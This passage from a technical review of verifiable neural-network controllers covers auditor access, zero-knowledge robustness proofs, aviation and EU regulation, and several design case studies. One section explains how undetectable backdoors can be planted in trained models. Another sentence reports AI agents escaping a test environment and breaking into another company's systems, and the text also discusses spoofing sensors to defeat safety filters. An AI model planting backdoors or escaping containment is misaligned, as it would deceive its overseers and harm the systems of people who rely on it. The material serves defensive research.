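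The extra conditions could also mislead an accident investigator into concluding that the wet road contributed to the braking. These explanations therefore suit a driver or a customer better than an investigator, who should get the actual rule in confidence.

### Letting auditors inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor needs more than queries. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for the worst inputs. In control, most of the verifiers described earlier also need the weights, along with the plant model, to produce a proof.

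Casper and colleagues also recommend giving auditors the code, the training data and the results of internal tests. If the records show that a car's controller was never trained on wet roads, for example, the auditor can test it on wet roads first.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum necessary for an audit and points out that they show how the system really behaves, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access.

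In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that the benefit of deeper access depends on the audit question. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could access.

| Audit question | Effect of more queries or examples | Effect of deeper access |
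|---|---|---|
| How differently does a classifier treat two groups? | error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor network is large enough | error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | little gain beyond about 100 queries per model | score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Is a language model's answer a lie? | score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | score rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then hardly at all |

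In the last two rows, the score is the chance that the auditor network rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first question is about an average of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate by querying the model. An auditor could probably estimate a controller's average energy use in a similar way. In the second task, the false answers were chosen to look plausible, so the auditor learned nothing from outputs alone. The case for deeper access is therefore strongest when the auditor has reason to distrust the owner.

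None of these tasks involved searching for a rare, dangerous failure, and the classifiers in the first two had only five inputs. Access also did not make the lie detectors reliable in new situations. With full access and all the training examples, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds.

Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to give auditors access without letting the weights leak:

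- An interface can let auditors run their own analyses on the owner's computers without copying the weights.
- Auditors can work at the owner's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities.
- Contracts and laws can impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. However, an interface may protect a small controller less well than a large model. If each answer gives the cruise controller's command and that command's sensitivity to all five inputs, about 300 answers contain as many numbers as the network has weights. The owner would have to limit the number of answers or trust the auditor.

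Supervised access can also be too narrow to be useful. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An audit report should therefore state what the auditors could see, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

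Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, could let an auditor run tests without seeing the weights or showing the owner the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in production. It also mentions dividing an audit among several auditors. For a control system, one auditor could receive the network and another the plant model. This would prevent either auditor from leaking both, but also from verifying the closed loop alone.

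### Proving a property of a hidden network

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a manufacturer could use one to prove that its controller has a safety property while keeping the weights secret, even from the auditor.

The most capable published system for proving that small input changes cannot alter a network's decision is PANDA, which Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Certified but Private*. It builds on CROWN, the backward bound propagation that α,β-CROWN also uses, and works in four steps:

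1. The owner and the auditor agree on an input, the size of the permitted changes, the network's architecture and the property to prove.
2. The owner privately runs CROWN on the network and records every intermediate result.
3. The owner publishes commitments to the weights and these results. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: nobody can read its contents, and the owner cannot change them later.
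4. The owner produces a proof that the sealed numbers follow from one another correctly, and the auditor's computer checks it.

PANDA saves time by searching for good bounds outside the proof and proving only that the chosen bounds are valid. For a ReLU, the upper line has to match the neuron's output only at the two ends of its input range. Because a ReLU's graph never curves downwards, the line then lies on or above it everywhere in between. For smooth, S-shaped neurons, four points are enough. The table gives average times on one processor core.

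| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions for a lunar lander, two hidden layers of 64 | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |
| Recognising digits, two hidden layers of 1,024 | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| Recognising digits, three hidden layers of 1,024 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| The same with smooth (tanh) neurons | 334 s | 14 s | 32 MB |

The largest networks have 2.9 million weights. An earlier system, FairProof, handled only about 100, because its proving time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Secrecy still adds a lot of computing time. On the largest ReLU network, CROWN alone takes 0.44 s, and PANDA takes about 500 times as long.

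The measured version of PANDA also did not hide everything, because for simplicity it used variants of the cryptographic protocols without zero knowledge. Its developers estimate that adding zero knowledge would increase proving time by a small constant factor. PANDA also reveals the network's architecture, and its proofs apply to a rounded version of the network. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had proved, but rounding is not guaranteed to preserve every result. Another system, Azkaban, accounts for rounding, but it is slower and its proofs are much larger.

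Each PANDA proof covers small changes around one input, far less than a closed-loop proof covers. The lunar lander network is as large as the two controllers in the ARCH-COMP navigation benchmark. For the controller trained on sets, CROWN-Reach divided the starting range into 25 pieces. At 37 s per piece, bounding the hidden network for a single control step would take about 15 minutes on one core. The ordinarily trained controller needed 640 pieces, which would take six and a half hours. These estimates leave out the plant, but they suggest that training a controller to be verifiable would also make confidential proofs much faster to produce. The auditor would still have to check that the machine runs the same hidden network that the proof covers.

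Another approach lets an auditor and a system's owner compute the bounds together without revealing their data to each other. The auditor could use this to keep test cases secret from the owner. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, report times of 0.1 to 200 s. But the method assumes that both sides follow the procedure, so it offers little protection against an owner who cheats.

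For much larger models, zero-knowledge methods can prove that an output came from a particular model, but not that the output was safe. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated the technique as still needing research at the scale of the largest models, because of the computation it requires. The proofs are quickly getting faster. *Sable* (2026) proves the output of a model with 32 billion parameters in about 15 to 24 milliseconds per token (a word or part of one). This is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter than an earlier system, partly because of better hardware. Sable does not yet hide the model's weights, but another recent system does, at a similar speed per active parameter. After an accident, such a proof could show which model issued a command.

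### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Even an auditor with full access can miss a flaw that the trainer hid on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest contractor who trains a classifier for a client. The contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

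The first construction works on any model and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether the fine details of an input, such as the last digits of a number, contain a valid signature. If so, it gives the answer the contractor chose. Without the key, no efficient algorithm limited to querying the model can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

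The second construction is hard to detect even for an auditor who inspects the weights and the training data. The contractor follows the agreed training method exactly but uses specially prepared numbers in place of random ones. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from one trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, random-feature models and networks with one hidden layer.

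A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, so it would not certify a backdoored network. But if an efficient sound verifier certified backdoor-free networks from the same training method, its results would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. No efficient algorithm can tell the two apart, so the verifier must also fail to certify nearly all the backdoor-free networks.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The backdoor is a secret pattern that changes the input substantially but leaves the output almost the same. In a camera-based controller, it could hide a real change in the scene.

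Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector can detect this backdoor with an advantage of only about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where the first layer compresses n inputs to m values. The advantage is around 1% for 10,000-fold compression and around 10% for 100-fold. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that people without the key to the 2022 backdoor for random features can efficiently find input changes that work better than the contractor's.

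The danger depends on what the attacker controls. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence training only through the data's labels cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If training can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. However, the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, and the result does not apply to a contractor who chooses the random numbers or edits the weights.

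A client could therefore supply the random numbers and demand proof that the contractor followed the agreed training method. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested this in 2022, but noted that it does not help much if the client also relies on the contractor's expertise to choose the method. Such proofs still require a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which develops proofs of training for language models, reports 16 to 131 s for one challenge of 512 tokens, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters.

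Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this by replacing one query with several random ones. Suppose the correct command is u = −0.5x, and a network π gives it for all but 1% of inputs. The client can pick a random r and compute π(x + r) − π(r), which equals −0.5x if both answers are correct. If x + r and r are each distributed like ordinary inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the attacker chose x. With five independent choices of r, the chance that most results are wrong is below one in 10,000.

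This defence works only if the correct answers have a simple structure, such as a nearly linear one. In that case, a control engineer might prefer a linear controller from the start.

A control system can also be protected by a safety filter. If the filter has accurate measurements and a good enough plant model, it stops a backdoor from causing a failure, as it does with any other fault in the network. For small networks, a closed-loop proof can also rule out such failures. The proof for the cruise controller covers every starting state in the benchmark, so no backdoor can break the distance rule there as long as the measurements are accurate.

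### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be both transparent and secure. These systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers (the organisations that use the system) instructions for interpreting its output and using it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them.

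Article 15 requires the system to be accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. Providers must take appropriate measures against poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The backup controller in a Simplex system serves this purpose.

After a postponement in 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under certain EU laws. Cars have their own approval rules, so Articles 13 and 15 do not apply to them directly.

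The Act gives different information to different audiences:

- Deployers receive the instructions.
- Authorities can demand the technical documentation. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient, and they must keep it confidential.
- The public can look up many high-risk systems in an EU database, but providers register those for critical infrastructure at national level instead.

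Guidance for industrial operators also covers both vendor disclosure and data protection. In December 2025, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia and several allies published non-binding principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical plants. The agencies encourage operators to ask vendors how their products use AI, to protect sensitive operational data, and to keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms.

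The duties of transparency and security therefore conflict less than they may seem to. Neither article requires a provider to publish a controller's weights or plant model. The main difficulty is that an attacker can become a deployer by buying the product through a company, and then receives the same instructions as other deployers. A provider can reduce this risk by choosing what the instructions include. For example, it can specify that a distance sensor must be accurate to within 5 cm without listing the false readings that caused failures in testing.

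## How should a designer choose between these designs?

Provable networks, readable controllers and verified safeguards each solve part of the problem, so the best choice depends on the machine. The adaptive cruise control benchmark is simple enough for a designer to compare four designs on it, but choosing between them depends mostly on factors outside the controller: how bad a failure would be, whether the machine can stop safely, and who can reach its sensors.

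### Four designs for cruise control

The first design is a classical controller with a proof. It commands the acceleration that would bring the car to its set speed, unless that exceeds the limit from the barrier condition for the distance rule,

(v_lead − v + αh)/1.4.

Here v_lead and v are the two cars' speeds and h is the margin in the rule. The margin then never becomes negative, however long the drive, provided the brakes can deliver the command. With α = 0.5 and a lead car that brakes at 2 m/s², the benchmark's starting ranges never require braking much harder than 4 m/s². A full proof would also need to include the short lag between command and acceleration.

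The second design is the benchmark's network, and the third is a decision tree distilled from it. The fourth is a large policy, perhaps camera-based, with a safety filter on its output. The filter can enforce the same acceleration limit as the classical controller. If it does, the same safety proof covers both designs, and they differ only in how the car drives when the limit allows more than one acceleration.

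In the table, M marks entries based on a published measurement or machine-checked proof for this benchmark or a similar car-following task, and R marks entries based on reasoning.

| | Classical controller | Small certified network | Distilled tree | Large policy behind a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | model predictive control matches a network if its model is accurate (M) | about 6% above the lowest cost (M) | probably close to the network's (R) | little room for improvement on this task (R) |
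| Guarantee | distance rule, no time limit (R) | distance rule for 5 s from the stated starting ranges (M) | none yet, but quick to check if the tree is small (R) | no collision, no time limit, for any policy (M) |
| Readability | one formula (R) | none in practice (R) | each decision, but perhaps not the whole tree (R) | the filter only (R) |
| What a leak gives an attacker | the exact response to any reading (R) | white-box attacks, of little extra use with three varying inputs (R) | every threshold (R) | strong attacks on the policy's camera inputs, and the filter's limits (R) |
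| Computation per command | a few operations (R) | 1,720 multiplications (R) | about ten comparisons for 1,024 leaves (R) | millions of operations or more (R) |

The performance figures come from *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019), which trained a network to keep a one-second gap behind another car while limiting effort and jerk. When the test matched the model and the training range, the network's objective value was 5.8% worse than that of a benchmark solution that optimised the whole run at once. Model predictive control (MPC) with a long enough horizon did as well as the network. The network got worse outside its training range, but it beat MPC when the model had large errors, such as omitted delays. Newer learning algorithms may do better, but on an accurate model they could remove only that 5.8% difference. The study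 tested neither the formula above nor a certified network, so any performance lost to certification remains unknown.

The unlimited guarantee in the last column comes from *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025). The paper uses a theorem prover to prove that a car avoids collisions on a straight lane if its commands satisfy certain conditions, even if its reaction time and braking force vary within limits. This is weaker than the distance rule, but it leaves the policy more freedom. A similar proof for cruise control, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, requires only a distance of at least c²/(2B), where c is the closing speed and B is the rate at which braking can reduce it. If B is 5 m/s², a car at 30 m/s approaching another at 20 m/s needs 10 m under this condition and 52 m under the distance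 rule.

The classical controller is the best choice for this task. It has the broadest guarantee against breaking the distance rule, anyone can read it, and the learned alternatives offer little extra performance. A large policy is worthwhile when the car also has to recognise a cyclist or change lanes, which no short formula can do.

### Five questions, in order

The designer should first ask how bad the worst failure could be, because the answer can settle the choice. If the worst outcome is an office that gets too warm, a good test record is enough, and the designer can pick the controller that performs best. If people could die, the scale of use matters as well. A fault that occurs once in a million hours would occur once a day, on average, across a million cars that each drive an hour a day. Testing can rarely establish rates that low, so the designer needs a proof about the controller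 or about something that restrains it.

**Is there a trusted plant model and a safe fallback?** The answers narrow the choice to one of four approaches.

| | Safe fallback exists | No safe fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | any policy behind a verified filter | a controller that is itself verified, or a strict limit on the learned part |
| No trusted model | wide safety margins set by experiment | tests only, so no learned controller where failure could kill |

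A fallback is safe only if it works from every state in which the monitor might use it. Prebet and colleagues describe three ways to use the same proof, depending on the fallback. A monitor can replace an unsafe command with the fallback's command. A shield can instead choose the network's most probable safe action. For example, a network might assign probabilities of 50% to accelerating, 30% to holding speed and 20% to braking. If only accelerating is unsafe, the shield holds speed, whereas a monitor might brake. The third way is to verify before deployment that the network never chooses an unsafe action, which suits machines without an obvious fallback.

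Their case study also gives reason to doubt the model. The simulator that came with it did not match its written specification. Even after they tried to fix the differences, verification of two trained networks found numerous unsafe decisions. A network can learn to drive safely in a simulator and still break the rules of the model used in the proof.

**How many states and inputs are there?** Closed-loop verifiers can handle small networks in systems with up to about a dozen state variables. If there are few enough states to list, a designer can also check every one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. The official collision-avoidance design for drones stores its advice in a table that exceeds 2 GB even after heavy reduction, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of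 memory. A safety net replaces such a table with a neural network and a short list of the entries the network gets wrong. At run time, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if the entry it needs isn't there.

The best networks had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons and reproduced at least 97% of the entries. With the list added, the output matched the table at every grid point, and the system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. But aircraft also fly through states between the grid points, which this check does not cover. An earlier version of the method verified whole boxes of states, though only for one time setting and fixed speeds. Agreement with the table also does not show that the table's advice is safe.

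For larger or continuous problems, it helps to search for the controller and its proof, or certificate, together. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026), language models and classical search methods proposed the numbers in a spacecraft controller and its certificate, and a separate program checked each pair. On a docking task, every run found new certified designs when the search kept certified candidates for further improvement, and no run did otherwise. Looking for certificates afterwards succeeded for only 2 of the 9,399 controllers produced by a search without verification.

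The finished controller is an explicit formula, so no language model runs on the spacecraft. On the docking task, a classical optimiser that chose certificates for the same goal did about as well as the best language model, so language models were not essential to the result. On a task that involved turning a spacecraft, the typical result of every search method was worse than that of a hand-tuned controller.

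The designer can usually plan for ordinary measurement errors if only trusted staff can reach the sensors. If outsiders can reach them too, the proof has to cover deliberate errors as well, and the filter should have at least one sensor that an attacker cannot easily reach. Camera inputs need the most caution because an attacker who knows the network can make many tiny changes to an image that add up to a large change in the network's output.

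**Who must understand the system?** An engineer who has to fix individual decisions needs a formula or a small tree, while an operator who only has to know when the system is safe can manage with a readable filter around an unreadable policy. This question comes last because readability cannot make up for a missing proof or an exposed sensor, but a designer can use it to choose between designs that are otherwise equally good.

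### A drone and a process plant

A delivery drone above a busy street can kill someone if it falls. It cannot stop safely in the air, because switching off the motors makes it crash. It could hover or land as a fallback, but both require working motors, sensors and software. The fallback is therefore another flight controller, and the designer has to prove that it can recover the drone from a tumble or a gust. Current verifiers can handle the twelve state variables of a standard drone model if the neural network is small. Outsiders on the ground can interfere with radio positioning signals, so the stabilising controller should not depend on those signals.

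These answers favour a classical or small certified controller to keep the drone stable and a larger learned system to plan its route. If a learned system must also help fly the drone, the designer can limit its share of the command. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) does this for a simulated F-18 fighter recovering from loss of control. The learned policy supplies part of the command, and a classical sliding-mode controller pushes the aircraft back whenever it strays from the intended motion. A filter also limits how far and how fast the control surfaces move. This combination gave the best overall results in the recovery trials.

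A simplified version shows how the proof works. Let s be the deviation from the intended motion, and suppose

ds/dt = w + ℓ − K·sign(s),

where w is a gust of at most 1, ℓ is the learned part of the command, at most 2, and K is the strength of the classical correction. Even if the gust and the learned part both push the wrong way, they add up to at most 3, so any K above 3 reduces the deviation. The actuators must be able to deliver both parts together. If their limit is 6, K = 4 works. If the learned part could reach 3, K would have to exceed 4 and the total would exceed 7, so the proof would fail. Giving more authority to the learned policy therefore also requires more for the correction, and the actuators limit the sum.

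A chemical reactor can fail even more disastrously than a drone, but it can usually shut down. The shutdown logic may need only a few temperature and pressure measurements, even if the main controller uses many more. A simple, separate shutdown system is therefore the natural choice, and the owner can pair it with any main controller. MPC is still the obvious first candidate, and replacing it with a learned controller is justified only by a measured improvement.

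Shutting down takes time, so it needs a proof too. Suppose the reactor becomes dangerous at 200 °C, can heat up by another 12 °C after the feed stops, and has a thermometer accurate to within 3 °C. The system must shut down at a reading of 185 °C. If engineers can prove that the further rise is at most 6 °C, the threshold can go up to 191 °C, which lets the plant run hotter if that improves its yield.

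### How combined components affect each other

A conservative threshold also makes the reactor easier to disrupt. If the reactor normally runs at 180 °C, an attacker can trigger a 185 °C shutdown by raising the reading by 5 °C, but would have to raise it by 11 °C if the threshold were 191 °C. Neither attack hurts anyone, but the owner may lose days of production with each unnecessary shutdown. Similarly, the delivery robot in the first study by Jäger and colleagues stayed on its slow backup for at least 12.45 s after each switch, so an attacker who could trigger its monitor five times a minute would keep it slow permanently.

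Lowering the reading is much more dangerous than raising it. If the thermometer reads 10 °C too low, the reactor reaches 195 °C before the system reacts, and the temperature can then climb to 207 °C. The shutdown logic works as its designers proved, but their proof assumed a thermometer error of at most 3 °C. In theory, a perfect filter need not reduce performance, but even it guarantees nothing if an attacker controls the measurements it uses.

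Extra sensors help if the designer combines them carefully. With two thermometers, a rule that shuts a reactor down when either reading is too high lets an attacker who controls one of them cause false shutdowns. A rule that requires both readings to be too high lets the same attacker prevent a necessary shutdown. With three thermometers and a rule that requires any two high readings, an attacker who controls only one can do neither. This protection disappears if all three send their readings through the same hacked computer.

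Zheng and colleagues recommend that every learned component have a written statement of the sensor quality and delays it assumes, and that it output "unknown" when those conditions fail. The filter can then react before bad data lead to a bad command. The reactor can respond to "unknown" by shutting down, although this means an attacker who jams a sensor still causes a costly interruption. The drone has to switch to a controller that can fly without the affected sensor.

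A simple backup is easy to prove safe, but if its design is public, an attacker can easily work out what triggers it and which pump or valve it depends on, then disable that part first. The designer should assume that attackers know the backup and protect the equipment it needs. Making the backup more complicated would weaken the safety proof.

Combining components also affects maintenance. If the owner retrains a certified network or distils a new tree, the old proof no longer applies, whereas a filter's proof still holds after any change to the policy behind it. This is a strong reason to use filters in products that are updated often.

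### What safety standards accept

Aviation has the most developed rules for learned components, though most are still drafts. Engineers give each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. For ordinary software, they trace each line of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neither method works for a neural network, because no weight corresponds to a requirement and a single test can exercise every neuron.

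The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants "learning assurance" instead, meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. This includes measurable limits on how much worse the network may perform on new data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that are below levels A and B and were trained on labelled examples before deployment. EASA also does not relax its requirements merely because a network is part of a larger system, so a designer should not assume that adding a filter will lower the level required of the network behind it.

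The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. It has agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, on how to show that a small network complies with the rules. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. More generally, the FAA asks for evidence about the finished network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to input changes, and its behaviour outside the conditions it was designed for.

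| Document | Scope | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983, a joint European and US aviation standard | levels C and D, supervised learning only | draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation | proposed on 10 November 2025 |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
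| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | overview of AI and functional safety in all industries | published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, part 3 | examples of how to apply the successor to TR 5469 | committee draft, comments closed on 11 April 2026 |

The joint standard has been delayed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to address. The first edition leaves out security and human factors. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible committee's page, lists a separate security report for the end of 2026 and an analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027. For now, the standard will not cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as the one that beat professional drone pilots.

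EASA is moving towards such controllers. It says its new concept paper covers reinforcement learning and operations without a person present (EASA, 2026). But the paper is guidance and is still being revised. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would bring the general requirements into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Researchers have proposed ways to fill the gap. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building a structured safety argument and tries it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding with anything.

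Outside aviation, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes three uses of AI that closely match the designs above. AI can carry out a safety function itself, as a certified network does when nothing else protects the drone. Conventional safety functions can guard equipment that AI controls, as the reactor's shutdown system does. AI can also help to design a safety function, as the language models did for the spacecraft. The successor series keeps these three categories, and BSI, the British standards body, says the series' scope includes how security threats affect safety.

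Using AI only during design may be the easiest of the three to get approved. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may not need formal approval, called qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A checked certificate for a simple control formula comes close to meeting that condition, but engineers still have to confirm that the certificate proves the right property and that the plant model is accurate.
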